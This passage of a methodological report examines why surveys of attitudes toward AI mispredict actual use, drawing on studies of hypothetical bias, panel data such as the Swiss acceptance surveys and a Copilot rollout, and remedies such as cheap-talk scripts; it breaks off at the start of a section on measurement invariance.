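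A manager's rules don't average out like this, because they affect the whole department in the same direction. If causes like these account for 5% of the variance in use, the correlation across departments of 100 falls from 0.72 to 0.38. So the hospital could rank its departments by attitude with some confidence if they all had the same tool, training and rules, but it should be more careful if each manager had set their own. The same problem arises with countries. Expectations that AI would improve people's lives were higher in Italy than in the US, but more Americans were using it.

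## Hypothetical answers and real choices

Many surveys about AI ask people to imagine a choice. A hospital might ask its nurses whether they would let an AI tool summarise a patient's notes when none of them has access to the tool. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly by asking people what they would pay for things, and have usually found that people overstate what they would do. In a recent experiment on everyday AI use, however, people understated how much they would use AI.

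### Telling it apart from other errors

A nurse might say on Monday that she would use the tool, then write Friday's summary by hand. She may have changed her mind because a colleague showed her one of the tool's mistakes, in which case her answer was accurate when she gave it. She may have wanted to use the tool but run out of time, which is an example of the intention–behaviour gap. The third possibility, and the only one that is hypothetical bias, is that her answer was wrong from the start because nothing depended on it and she didn't picture herself typing in the request.

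Researchers isolate the effect of a choice being hypothetical by giving one group a real choice and asking a similar group, at the same time, to imagine the same choice. Since no time passes, a difference between the groups can't come from people changing their minds or forgetting a plan. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, did this with $5 that participants had earned in the experiment. Of those who imagined the choice, 61.3% said they would give the money to children with cancer, while 29.7% of those with the real choice gave it.

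People's wish to look good may explain part of that difference, since saying yes costs nothing and sounds generous. Lee lists this wish among the possible causes of hypothetical bias, along with the lack of consequences and people's limited ability to predict their own behaviour. But the wish to look good can also affect real choices that other people can see, as well as answers about the past, such as students' reports of their own AI use.

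### What people say they would pay

Most of the evidence is about money. According to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), interest in the subject grew after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because lawyers had to work out what it was worth to clean up the oil and protect Alaska's wildlife. A clean coast has no market price, so researchers asked people what they would pay for one.

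*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to ask for real and hypothetical payments. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few extreme results raised the mean to 2.60. If people tell a company they would pay $20 a month for an AI assistant, dividing by the median ratio gives about $15, while dividing by the mean gives less than $8.

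Later reviews found that people overstate what they would spend by a factor of about two. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies, and Crane reports that stated spending in them was almost double real spending. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies, also found a factor of two. Hu told Crane that even this estimate could be too low, because a mock shop in a laboratory differs from a real one and people sometimes know that researchers are watching them.

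Murphy and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with the stated amount. They report almost no bias for a stated $10 and overstatement by a factor of two for a stated $32.50. But their simplest model gives a factor of 1.84 for a stated $7.18, so it's unclear how steeply the bias grows. Some of the growth would appear even if people exaggerated all amounts equally, because the highest stated amounts include more answers that are too high by chance and so exceed real payments by more.

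Hypothetical answers can be too low as well. Lee also asked how much money people would need to stay off Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 when the choice was hypothetical, about two thirds below the $15.61 when it was real. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) collected 86 comparisons in which people named a price for giving something up or putting up with something, and found no bias or a milder one in most of them. A company therefore can't assume that halving its customers' answers will correct them.

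### Simple tasks with a chatbot at hand

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people know how often they would use AI. Their three experiments had 2,691 participants, in samples chosen to represent American adults. The experiments used twelve types of task, each with an easy and a harder version, and every task took less than five minutes. For example, the easy versions of two tasks were to add 27 and 56 and to name one Olympic medallist, and the harder versions were to add seven numbers and to name five medallists.

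In the first experiment, 498 people did four tasks each. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared below the answer box, and they could use or ignore it. A separate group read the tasks without doing them and said whether they would prefer to do each one independently or with the help of an AI model.

| Tasks | Said they would prefer AI | Used AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% | 1.4 | 14 points |
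| Easy | 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 18 points |
| Harder | 46% | 57% | 1.2 | 11 points |

The ratios differ too much for a single correction factor to work. Multiplying every stated rate by 1.4 would forecast 28% for the easy tasks, which is ten points too low, and 64% for the harder ones, which is seven points too high. Adding 14 points to each rate would leave errors of only three or four points, but neither method works for individual tasks. Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of the people who had to find one used AI. Someone who knew only the stated rates would have ranked the two difficulty levels correctly but could not have known how much to add.

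The second experiment compared expected and actual savings. One group of 600 predicted how long tasks would take, and 1,001 people did the tasks, with the researchers randomly deciding who had to use AI and who had to work without it. The average times were:

| | Without AI | With AI | Saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

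People predicted their own speed well but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. They seem to have overlooked the time needed to write prompts, which took 49 seconds on average, and to deal with the replies, which took another 38. On the easy tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower. Their mistake was much smaller for help in general, as they expected to save only about 11 seconds when they imagined help from a highly intelligent person instead.

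Yu and colleagues describe much of this AI use as inefficient. That description fits the time people spent on the easy tasks, although AI saved about a minute and a half on writing a longer product review. It fits effort less well, because people who had to use AI rated the work about 0.6 points less demanding on a seven-point scale, and AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks. They had predicted a reduction of 0.9 points, so they overestimated the benefit. In the other two experiments, AI users reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone, but those participants chose whether to use AI, and people who found a task hard may have been more likely to use it.

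The mistaken belief about how much time AI saves may help explain why people use it for sums they could do in their heads, but it can't easily explain why they use it more than they say they will. The group that gave the stated rate of 33% also expected AI to save nearly a minute per task. If that belief makes people use AI, it should also have made this group say they would.

The third experiment points to another explanation, which is that using AI makes people more likely to use it again. The researchers had some of the 592 participants do two tasks with AI, some do two tasks alone, and some fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. People who had used it before chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had filled in the questionnaire used AI about as often as those who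 had worked alone, so the difference arose because using AI raised later use, not because working alone lowered it.

Participants' reasons for using AI included curiosity, wanting to check an answer, and already being in the middle of using the chatbot. One wrote, "I used AI because it was there." People who had used AI agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, though working alone usually was faster on these easy tasks. The test came immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether two tasks with a chatbot change anyone's habits. Participants who were told to use AI may also have inferred that the researchers approved of it.

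This carryover could explain part of the gap in the first experiment. People did easy and harder tasks in a random mix, and someone who opened the chatbot to add seven numbers may have kept using it to add two. They chose AI for 38% of easy tasks, compared with the stated 20%. In the third experiment, people who hadn't just used AI chose it for about 28% of easy tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't all the same, but people asked about one task at a time probably don't consider how the task before it would affect their choice.

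Attitudes did help predict who used the chatbot. In the first experiment, each extra point on AIAS-4, Grassini's four-item attitude scale, was associated with about 30% higher odds of using AI on a task. How much people enjoyed thinking did not significantly predict use. But participants filled in the attitude scale after the tasks, so some may have rated AI highly because it had just helped them.

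### What the 14 points measure

Yu and colleagues say that people underestimate how much they use AI, but their design supports a narrower claim. One sample said what they would do and a separate sample made the actual choice, so the experiment shows an error in the average but can't show how many individuals were wrong. The researchers separated the samples because people who had just said they would work alone might have done so to be consistent. They also recruited each sample separately instead of assigning people at random, although both were meant to represent the same population.

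A bigger problem is that the survey asked how people would *prefer* to do a task, while the paper treats the answers as predictions. Someone can prefer to do sums unaided and still expect to ask the chatbot. Some people may also have been reluctant to admit that they would want help with 27 plus 56.

The survey answers and the measure of behaviour also differed in what counted as using AI. People had to choose between working independently and working with AI, but the researchers counted even a single prompt as AI use. Someone who solved the problem and then asked the chatbot to confirm the answer would have been right to say "independently" but still counted as a user.

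The question also left out the chatbot's position, directly below the answer box. Many people who wouldn't open another website to find a synonym will type a few words into a box that is already on the screen. The 14 points therefore include the effects of convenience and a loosely matched question as well as hypothetical bias. To separate them, researchers could show everyone the same page, then ask a random half whether they would type anything into the chatbot and let the other half do the task.

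The result is still useful for deciding where to put a tool. If the hospital asks nurses whether they would like AI help with notes and then builds a chatbot into the page where they write them, it should expect more use than the answers imply. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same if nurses have to log in to a separate system.

### A biased level and a biased effect

Some surveys measure a level, such as the share of patients who would accept a diagnosis from an AI. Others measure an effect, such as how much that share rises when a doctor checks the diagnosis. Researchers often estimate effects with a vignette experiment, in which they randomly vary one detail of a short description and compare the answers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, points out that hypothetical choices can distort either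 the level or the effect without distorting the other.

The first two rows below are invented examples in which half of the patients read that a doctor will check the diagnosis. The third uses the results for simple tasks, with difficulty as the detail that varies:

| Case | Imaginary choices | Real choices | Bias in level | Bias in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients exaggerate equally | 60% without check, 80% with | 40% without, 60% with | +20 points | 0 |
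| Errors cancel out | 50% without check, 70% with | 60% without, 60% with | 0 | +20 points |
| AI use on simple tasks | 20% on easy tasks, 46% on harder | 38% on easy, 57% on harder | −14 points | +7 points |

In the first row, the survey badly mispredicts how many patients will accept the diagnosis but exactly predicts how much the doctor's check increases acceptance. In the second row, the average answer is exactly right, but a hospital that relied on the survey would pay for checks that don't change anyone's choice.

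Fitzgerald expresses this with the equation

choice = α + β₁ × detail + β₂ × imaginary + β₃ × (detail × imaginary)

*Detail* is 1 for patients who read about the check, and *imaginary* is 1 for those whose choice is imaginary. The effect of the check is β₁ in real choices and β₁ + β₃ in imaginary ones, so β₃ is the bias in the effect. When half of the patients read about the check, the bias in the level is β₂ + β₃/2. In the second row, β₂ is −10 points and β₃ is 20, so the bias in the level is zero. Researchers who compare only the average real and imaginary answers can't work out β₃, because many combinations of β₂ and β₃ give the same bias in the level.

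On the simple tasks, people's answers implied that harder tasks would raise AI use by 26 points, but the actual rise was 19. The answers understated how much people use AI and overstated how much that use depends on difficulty. The second error is less certain than the first, because it was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues left out participants who had used AI on all or none of their tasks.

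The algebra is certain, but there is much less evidence about how often imaginary choices distort effects in practice. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both whether the stakes were real and something else. In one, which also varied the wording, people divided five euros with a stranger. The share they gave away was about nine percentage points higher when the money was imaginary. The estimated bias in the effect of the wording was larger and had the opposite sign, but it was very imprecise. In another experiment, people chose whether to buy a yogurt, and imaginary stakes raised purchases by 18 percentage points. The estimated bias in the effect of a virtual-reality shop was less than a third of that and not statistically significant.

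In the third experiment, people saw an arbitrary number before answering a numerical question, and the bias in that number's effect was 99.7% smaller than the bias in the level of their answers. This is weaker evidence for hypothetical questions than the percentage suggests, because it compares a one-point change in the arbitrary number with a complete switch from real to hypothetical stakes, a difference in scale that Fitzgerald acknowledges.

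To defend a vignette experiment on AI, its designers would therefore have to repeat at least part of it with real choices. They could, for instance, offer some patients an AI reading of a routine scan with a doctor's check and others the same reading without the check. Showing that average answers match average behaviour isn't enough to validate the experiment, nor is it enough to dismiss it that people exaggerate how often they would accept AI advice.

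Fitzgerald extends the argument to differences between groups. If doctors exaggerate and students don't, a survey can show a gap between them that doesn't exist in their behaviour, or hide one that does. The same could happen in a survey that asks men and women whether they would use an AI tool.

### Trust when money is at stake

Trust surveys usually ask how people feel about AI in general. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments that instead measured what people did, such as following advice, handing over a decision, paying for something or sharing data. Participants' earnings typically depended on their choices, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

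People's reliance on AI varied with circumstances that a general question about trust leaves out. They followed algorithmic advice more when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed, and time pressure also made them more willing to rely on it. Experienced workers were more reluctant because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice.

People can rely on AI without trusting it. In two experiments with real donations, participants handed moral decisions to AI more often than to another person. Irlenbusch's explanation is that this let them shift responsibility. Similarly, a nurse might distrust her hospital's AI tool but follow its recommendations because she expects less blame for any mistakes. If she truthfully reported her distrust in a survey, her answer would be a poor predictor of her behaviour.

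In other cases, people's stated attitudes to AI are a fair guide to how they spend their money. In auctions where people bid real money for art, average bids were almost the same for works by AI and by humans, but bids varied with people's attitudes. When people knew which works AI had made, those with favourable views of technology paid extra for them, while those hostile to AI preferred human work more strongly.

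In an experiment with music, people valued AI-generated songs as much as human ones until they learned that AI had made them, and then their willingness to pay fell sharply. Hostility to AI music may therefore predict what people do when a song is labelled as AI-generated, but not when it is unlabelled.

Privacy is the best-known case of people seeming to contradict themselves. Many say they are very worried about their data but share a lot of it. Hypothetical bias may explain this, but Irlenbusch describes other explanations. Privacy concerns had less influence on what people disclosed when they were mentally tired or in a good mood, and people disclosed more when they were competing with others for a benefit. Someone can therefore sincerely care about privacy and still share their data when they are tired.

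Hardly any of this research measures how much stated trust differs from reliance. To measure that, researchers would need to ask one group how far they would follow a particular system's advice, and give a similar group the same advice with money at stake. Irlenbusch also warns against treating more reliance as better. In one set of experiments, people followed poor advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

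### Driverless taxis

Many people say they are afraid of driverless cars, yet driverless taxis have been gaining passengers. Both can be true even if everyone answers honestly and behaves consistently.

Suppose a city has a million adults, and 600,000 of them say they would be afraid to ride. Over a year, the number who ride at least once a month grows from 20,000 to 100,000. All of these riders could come from the 400,000 who weren't afraid. If 20,000 of the riders had instead said they were afraid, about 3% of fearful adults would be riding, compared with 20% of the others. The question about fear would have been very good at identifying who was likely to ride, but nobody could have predicted from the answers that ridership was about to grow fivefold.

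That growth depends partly on how many cars the company runs, where they go and what they charge. A national survey also includes people who live nowhere near a driverless taxi and can't act on their opinion. And if the company counts rides instead of riders, a small group of daily commuters can produce a large increase.

The same person can also fear driverless cars and ride in them. Someone may be nervous about a car with no driver but more nervous about getting into a stranger's car at night, or may not want to wait another 20 minutes in the rain. A question about fear leaves out the alternatives that a real passenger always has.

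Hypothetical bias could still contribute to the gap between polls and ridership, but comparing a national poll with a company's passenger numbers can't show whether it does. To find out, researchers could go where the taxis already run, offer a random half of the people there a free ride on the spot, and ask the other half whether they would accept one. If 30% said they would accept and 50% got in, people would be underestimating their own willingness to ride.

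### Making answers more realistic

The least expensive remedy is a "cheap talk" script. Before asking the question, researchers explain that people often say they would spend more than they really would, and ask respondents to answer as if the choice were real. Researchers can also pay people for honest answers. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than respondents predicted. People tend to think that others share their views, so each person should expect their true answer to be more common than the others predict. If everyone else is honest, honesty therefore gives each person the best chance of a bonus.

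Lee tried each method alone and then both together:

| Method | Would donate the $5 | Median price of a week without Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 61.3% | $4.94 |
| Truth serum | 45.3% | $5.03 |
| Cheap talk | 47.9% | $10.64 |
| Both | 29.5% | $11.58 |
| Real choice | 29.7% | $15.61 |

Together, the two methods removed the bias in the donation experiment, while each alone removed at most about half of it. Lee suggests that the script makes people aware of errors they wouldn't otherwise notice, and that the bonus gives them a reason to correct those errors.

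The Facebook result also suggests that real choices can mislead. People in that group knew they might have to deactivate their accounts and let researchers check, and some of the $15.61 was probably compensation for the trouble and the loss of privacy. When Lee used both methods with another group and asked them to imagine the same procedure, their median was $15.00. So the combined method may have worked well, and the real choice may have overstated what Facebook was worth to people.

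Lee then used the combined method to estimate that twelve everyday AI services, such as credit card fraud alerts, are worth $189.1 billion a year in the United States. Nobody made a real choice about those services, so the estimate assumes that a method tested on donations and social media works equally well for AI.

Other remedies look even better in reviews. According to Crane, cheap talk reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41%, stressing that respondents' answers matter reduced it by 95%, and asking people how sure they were of their answers reduced it by 99%. If people say they would pay $20 for something but would really pay $10, these reductions would lower their stated amount to about $15.90, $10.50 and $10.10, respectively.

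These averages come from different studies of different goods, and an average can be close to perfect even when individual corrections are too large or too small. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) found strong evidence that certainty questions can overcorrect. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that cheap talk works better when the bias is larger, so a study in which the script changed nothing may have had little bias to correct.

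Reviews also disagree about which form of question produces less bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. But Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty* describes a review of 47 papers in which indirect methods overstated what people would pay by ten percentage points more than direct questions did. Indirect methods usually infer a price from people's choices between products.

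Researchers developed all of these remedies mainly for people who say yes too often, and the remedies could make forecasts of AI use worse. Researchers commonly use certainty questions to turn unsure yeses into noes. For the simple tasks, that would lower the 33% who said they would use AI, moving it further from the 47% who did. A script warning people not to exaggerate could do the same. The hospital would need at least a small comparison of its nurses' answers with their real behaviour to learn whether the answers are too high or too low before correcting them.

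Payment also can't help people who don't know how to describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent's choices could affect their bonus, so the instructions had real consequences. Even so, an AI that saw each person's 13 earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an AI that read their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The 3-point difference is small, and instructions gave better predictions for about a quarter of participants, but the results suggest that a few observed choices can predict later ones as well as a careful explanation can.

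The most direct remedy is to make the choice real. That can be expensive, so Fitzgerald recommends carrying out only some of the choices, selected at random, and telling participants so. The hospital could ask every nurse whether she wants the AI tool switched on in her account next month, then act on the answers of one nurse in ten. Each nurse would have a reason to answer as if the hospital would act on her choice. The hospital would learn how many nurses want the tool, but would still need the logs to see how often they use it.

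## How attitudes change with use

Using an AI tool can shape people's beliefs about it, whereas acceptance models assume that beliefs lead to use. For example, a nurse may call a tool useful because she has used it for a month and it saved her time. Her score would then partly describe her past use, and would be a worse guide to how colleagues who haven't started will respond.

### Several explanations for one correlation

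Suppose nurses' attitude scores correlate at 0.4 with their use of an AI tool. Liking the tool may lead them to use it, or using it may lead them to like it (reverse causation). A third factor may also raise both. For example, a nurse who has a lot to write has more reason to use the tool and to think well of it. If the amount of writing correlates at 0.63 with both attitude and use, it produces a correlation of about 0.4 between them (0.63 × 0.63), even if neither affects the other. A single survey gives only the 0.4, which is consistent with all three explanations.

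Researchers therefore have to assume a direction. *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025) models attitudes as a cause of AI use, while *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites research that treats experience as a cause of favourable attitudes. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which relates Americans' use of generative AI to their opinions of AI, states that data from one point in time can't settle the direction. Controlling for age or income doesn't settle it either, because this removes only the effects of third factors that researchers measured.

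Surveys from different years are also hard to compare because "AI" may no longer refer to the same thing. A respondent may have pictured a voice assistant in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2024. The average answer can then change even if nobody's opinion of voice assistants or ChatGPT has changed.

### What a panel adds

In a panel, researchers survey the same people more than once. They can then fit two equations, with 1 and 2 marking the first and second survey:

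use₂ = a × use₁ + b × attitude₁

attitude₂ = c × attitude₁ + d × use₁

If b is positive, then among nurses who used the tool equally at first, those who liked it more went on to use it more. If d is positive, then among nurses who liked it equally, those who used it more came to like it more.

Even this can mislead. Suppose all four measurements depend on how much writing a nurse has to do, which never changes, and every pair correlates at 0.5. Then b and d both equal (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33, although neither attitude nor use affects the other. With three or more surveys, researchers can separate a person's usual level from departures from it. *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement* (Xu, 2026) does this for Chinese undergraduates.

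*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* applied the same idea to a diary that design students kept over 14 teaching days. When students used AI more than usual, they felt slightly more confident about learning design the next day (a standardised effect of 0.043). When they felt more confident than usual, they used AI slightly more the next day (0.059). AI use and confidence may therefore influence each other, but weakly. However, confidence about learning design is not an attitude to AI, and opinions may take longer than a day to change.

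People also drop out of panels. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed museum staff from 2023 to 2026, and its panel shrank from 23 people to 19. Both collection researchers left, one of them strongly resistant to AI, so resistance in the interviews could decline without anyone changing their mind. The annual interviews may also have encouraged people to pay attention to AI and to tell a story of personal growth.

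Other panel studies ask different questions before and after people use AI. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) asked staff of a US state transport department what they expected from Microsoft's assistant Copilot and, after eight weeks with it, asked the same staff what they had experienced. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed software developers at an Italian company twice, but anonymously, so nobody could match the 17 people who answered the second survey to their earlier answers.

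### Lower acceptance in Switzerland

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a therapy and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, and weighted to match the population, the answers were:

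| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Outright rejection rose by six percentage points, but the overall shift was modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer fell from about 2.77 to 2.60, an eighth of a standard deviation. The fall was statistically significant in four or five of the seven cases (the paper gives both counts). The share of answers in which people wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

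Over the same period, the share of respondents who had tried ChatGPT rose from zero to 45%, including 15% who used it regularly. Use and outright rejection can rise together, since someone can ask a chatbot to draft a letter and still object to software deciding who leaves prison. The increase in rejection may also have come from people who hadn't tried ChatGPT. If the views of those who had tried it didn't change, a rise of 11 points among everyone else would produce the whole increase. The survey can't show whether that happened, because the researchers didn't question the same people twice.

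The meaning of "AI" may have shifted too, although both surveys gave the same definition. Its examples included Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but no chatbots. The surveys also asked people to think of systems "in use today and their obvious further developments", which had changed between 2022 and 2023. Baumann and colleagues accept that ideas of what counts as AI may have changed, and suggest that news about AI's errors also made people warier. They did not test whether earlier attitudes predicted later use or whether earlier use predicted later attitudes, and they asked about ChatGPT use only in 2023.

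### Copilot at a research organisation

By contrast, opinions of Copilot improved in Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*. A German research organisation gave 550 employees Copilot licences in May 2024. The researchers surveyed 106 of them that November and December and 90 the following March and April, using the same questions. On a scale from −3 to 3, scientists' average rating of Copilot's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09. Administrative staff's average rating rose from 0.94 to 1.35, but this increase was not statistically significant.

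Scientists and administrators may well have changed by the same amount, although Schmidt and colleagues think that scientists in particular learned where Copilot helps. The scientists' rise was 0.26 points larger, with a margin of error of roughly 0.75. In standard deviations the rises were almost equal, 0.42 for scientists and 0.38 for administrators. More scientists answered, which made it easier for their rise to reach significance.

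It's also uncertain how much anyone's attitude changed. Few people answered both surveys, so the researchers treated them as two separate samples. Fifteen fewer scientists took part in the second survey. If those fifteen had rated Copilot at −1.9 on average and everyone else had given the same rating again, the average would still have risen from 0.42 to 1.09. That case is extreme, because the fifteen would have to be nearly all of the harshest critics, but losing a smaller number of critics could explain part of the rise. Microsoft also released eight updates during the survey period, so employees may have liked Copilot more because it had improved.

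The analysis didn't compare individuals' ratings with how much they used Copilot, so it tested neither direction. The first survey came six months after the licences, so the surveys don't show what anyone thought before they could use it.

### The same people over 14 months

The best panel evidence on GAAIS, the twenty-item scale that the Chinese nurses answered, comes from an experiment on whether use changes attitudes. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to an assigned chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Satisfaction with AI rose 11 percentage points more in the first group than in the second, and perceived empathy rose 26 points more. General attitude rose only 1.8 points more (95% interval −1.9 to 5.6).

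The upper end of that interval is about 0.2 on the 1-to-5 scale, so the experiment rules out a large effect of this kind of use on general attitude but not a small one. The result for satisfaction is less certain than it appears, because the chatbot group started out less satisfied, which left more room to rise, and rated their assigned chatbot while the others rated AI agents in general.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. By then the two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly, but the averages for everyone had moved:

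| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS, positive items (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| GAAIS, negative items (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Motivation to use AI (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |

Suh and colleagues say that feelings toward AI faded while dependence grew. That conclusion holds only if a higher score on the negative items means more worry. Researchers often reverse those items, in which case the same numbers would mean that people became more worried, and Suh and colleagues don't state which scoring they used. The scoring also affects a total like the hospital's. Suppose the nurse with 68 points changed her answers by the average change from August 2024 to August 2025. She would lose three points on the twelve positive items. On the eight negative items, she would gain three if higher scores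 mean more worry, leaving her at 68, or lose three if the items were reversed, leaving her at 62.

Nobody tested whether GAAIS scores predicted later use in this panel, or whether everyday use predicted later scores. The closest substitute is motivation, meaning people's reasons for using AI, such as learning, fun or company. Motivation in August 2024 correlated at 0.31 with how often people reported using AI a year later. Earlier use correlated at 0.32 with later use and at 0.28 with motivation. When one equation includes both predictors, motivation has a weight of 0.24 and earlier use 0.25, so motivation improved the prediction beyond what earlier use alone provided. But motivation isn't the same as attitude, and Suh and colleagues had measured it more recently than earlier use, which gave it an advantage as a predictor.

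### Learning from clicks

In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled how attitudes and use affect each other, using browsing records instead of asking people for their opinions. The records came from 1,344 Americans who had opened ChatGPT at least twice between its release in November 2022 and May 2023. The researchers treated each lookup as a choice between ChatGPT and a search engine.

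In the model, people start with an uncertain belief about how useful ChatGPT is to them and revise it after each use:

new belief = old belief + V/(V + N) × (experience − old belief)

V is how uncertain the person is, and N is how much experiences vary by chance. If N is three times V, one experience moves the person's attitude a quarter of the way toward the value of that experience. Someone who starts at 0 and has a bad experience worth −4 moves to −1. Under the estimates for the larger of the model's two user groups, that drop would cut the chance of choosing ChatGPT for the next search from 35% to 16%.

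A person who wrongly decides that ChatGPT is unhelpful and stops using it gets no experiences that could correct the mistake. Ma and colleagues call this a belief trap. Someone who is too optimistic keeps using the tool and discovers its limits, so mistaken pessimism should last longer than mistaken optimism. A survey could then correctly predict that pessimists won't use a tool that would have helped them. In simulations, having slow learners use ChatGPT 200 to 400 times at the start made them about as unlikely to fall into the trap as fast learners.

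The model assumes that beliefs affect use and that use affects beliefs, so it tests neither assumption. It infers beliefs from choices, but a person may stop using ChatGPT for reasons other than beliefs, such as a ban at work, or only appear to stop after moving to a device that the software didn't track. Use can also lead to more use with little change of opinion, as the carryover experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests. Comparing the inferred beliefs with questionnaire answers would show whether the two measure the same thing.

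### The age of an answer

A forecast based on a survey should state when people answered and which products they had in mind. The answers can be much older than the paper that reports them. The Swiss paper came out in 2025, but its newest answers are from August 2023, and the Copilot paper's answers were ten months old when it came out. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracked opinions at Ulster University from 2024 to 2026, notes that most studies of AI in higher education collect data once and treat perceptions as stable.

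The hospital should record the tool's version, whether each nurse had already used the tool, and any definition of AI in the questionnaire. Baumann and colleagues suggest giving different respondents different definitions, which would show how much the answers depend on the definition.

### Moving averages and lasting differences

Falling averages matter less for forecasts that only need to rank people, as long as last year's enthusiasts are still the most enthusiastic.

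The panel data suggest that people mostly keep their rank relative to one another. Motivation in August 2024 correlated at 0.75 with motivation a year later, although the average fell. Suh and colleagues don't report this correlation for GAAIS, but it can be estimated from the published averages and the spread of individual changes. If scores were equally spread out in both years, it was roughly 0.8 for both the positive and the negative items. The same calculation for motivation gives 0.77, close to the actual 0.75. At a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of people would stay on the same side of the median. ATTARI-12 scores were no more stable than this over a single month, so much of the change in rank may be noise.

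*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* found that behaviour was similarly persistent. Among 372 medical students, taking part in AI-assisted diagnosis at one survey strongly predicted doing so at the next, with standardised effects of 0.64 and 0.68. Stable attitudes and stable use don't show that either predicts the other. The people who stayed in Suh and colleagues' panel were also older and less impulsive than those who left, and may have had steadier opinions.

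Baumann and colleagues report that gaps between groups widened in the Swiss survey, which seems to be a counterexample, but the growth in the education gap could be chance. University graduates' lead in average acceptance over people with advanced vocational education grew from 0.04 to 0.15 points, an increase of 0.11 with a margin of error of about 0.17. In both years, graduates were the most accepting and people with only general education the least. A forecaster with the 2022 results would have ranked the three groups correctly for 2023 but put outright rejection six points too low.

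## Whether scores mean the same in different countries

Suppose the hospital's owner also runs a hospital abroad, where nurses answer the same attitude questionnaire in their own language. They average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the nurses at home average 3.0. The owner can conclude that the nurses abroad like AI more, and will use the tool more, only if the scale relates to attitude in the same way in both countries. This condition is called measurement invariance.

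### Why a result may not hold abroad

When researchers report that a finding "does not hold" in another country, they may mean quite different things. Suppose perceived usefulness predicts use of the tool at home but hardly predicts it abroad:

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The scale works differently | The translated word for "performance" makes nurses think of inspections | Test the scale itself in both countries |
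| The relationship is different | Managers abroad decide who uses the tool, so nurses' opinions matter less | Compare the link with logged use, once the scale has passed its test |
| The original result was weak | The first study had few participants and a lucky sample | Repeat it at home with more people |

Researchers often overlook the third explanation, which is chance. If usefulness and use correlate at 0.30 among 100 nurses at home and at 0.10 among 100 nurses abroad, only the first correlation is statistically significant. The difference between the two correlations isn't significant (p is about 0.15), so it isn't good evidence of a cultural effect. Researchers would need about 360 nurses in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

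### Intercepts and loadings

Researchers describe each answer on a scale with the equation

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

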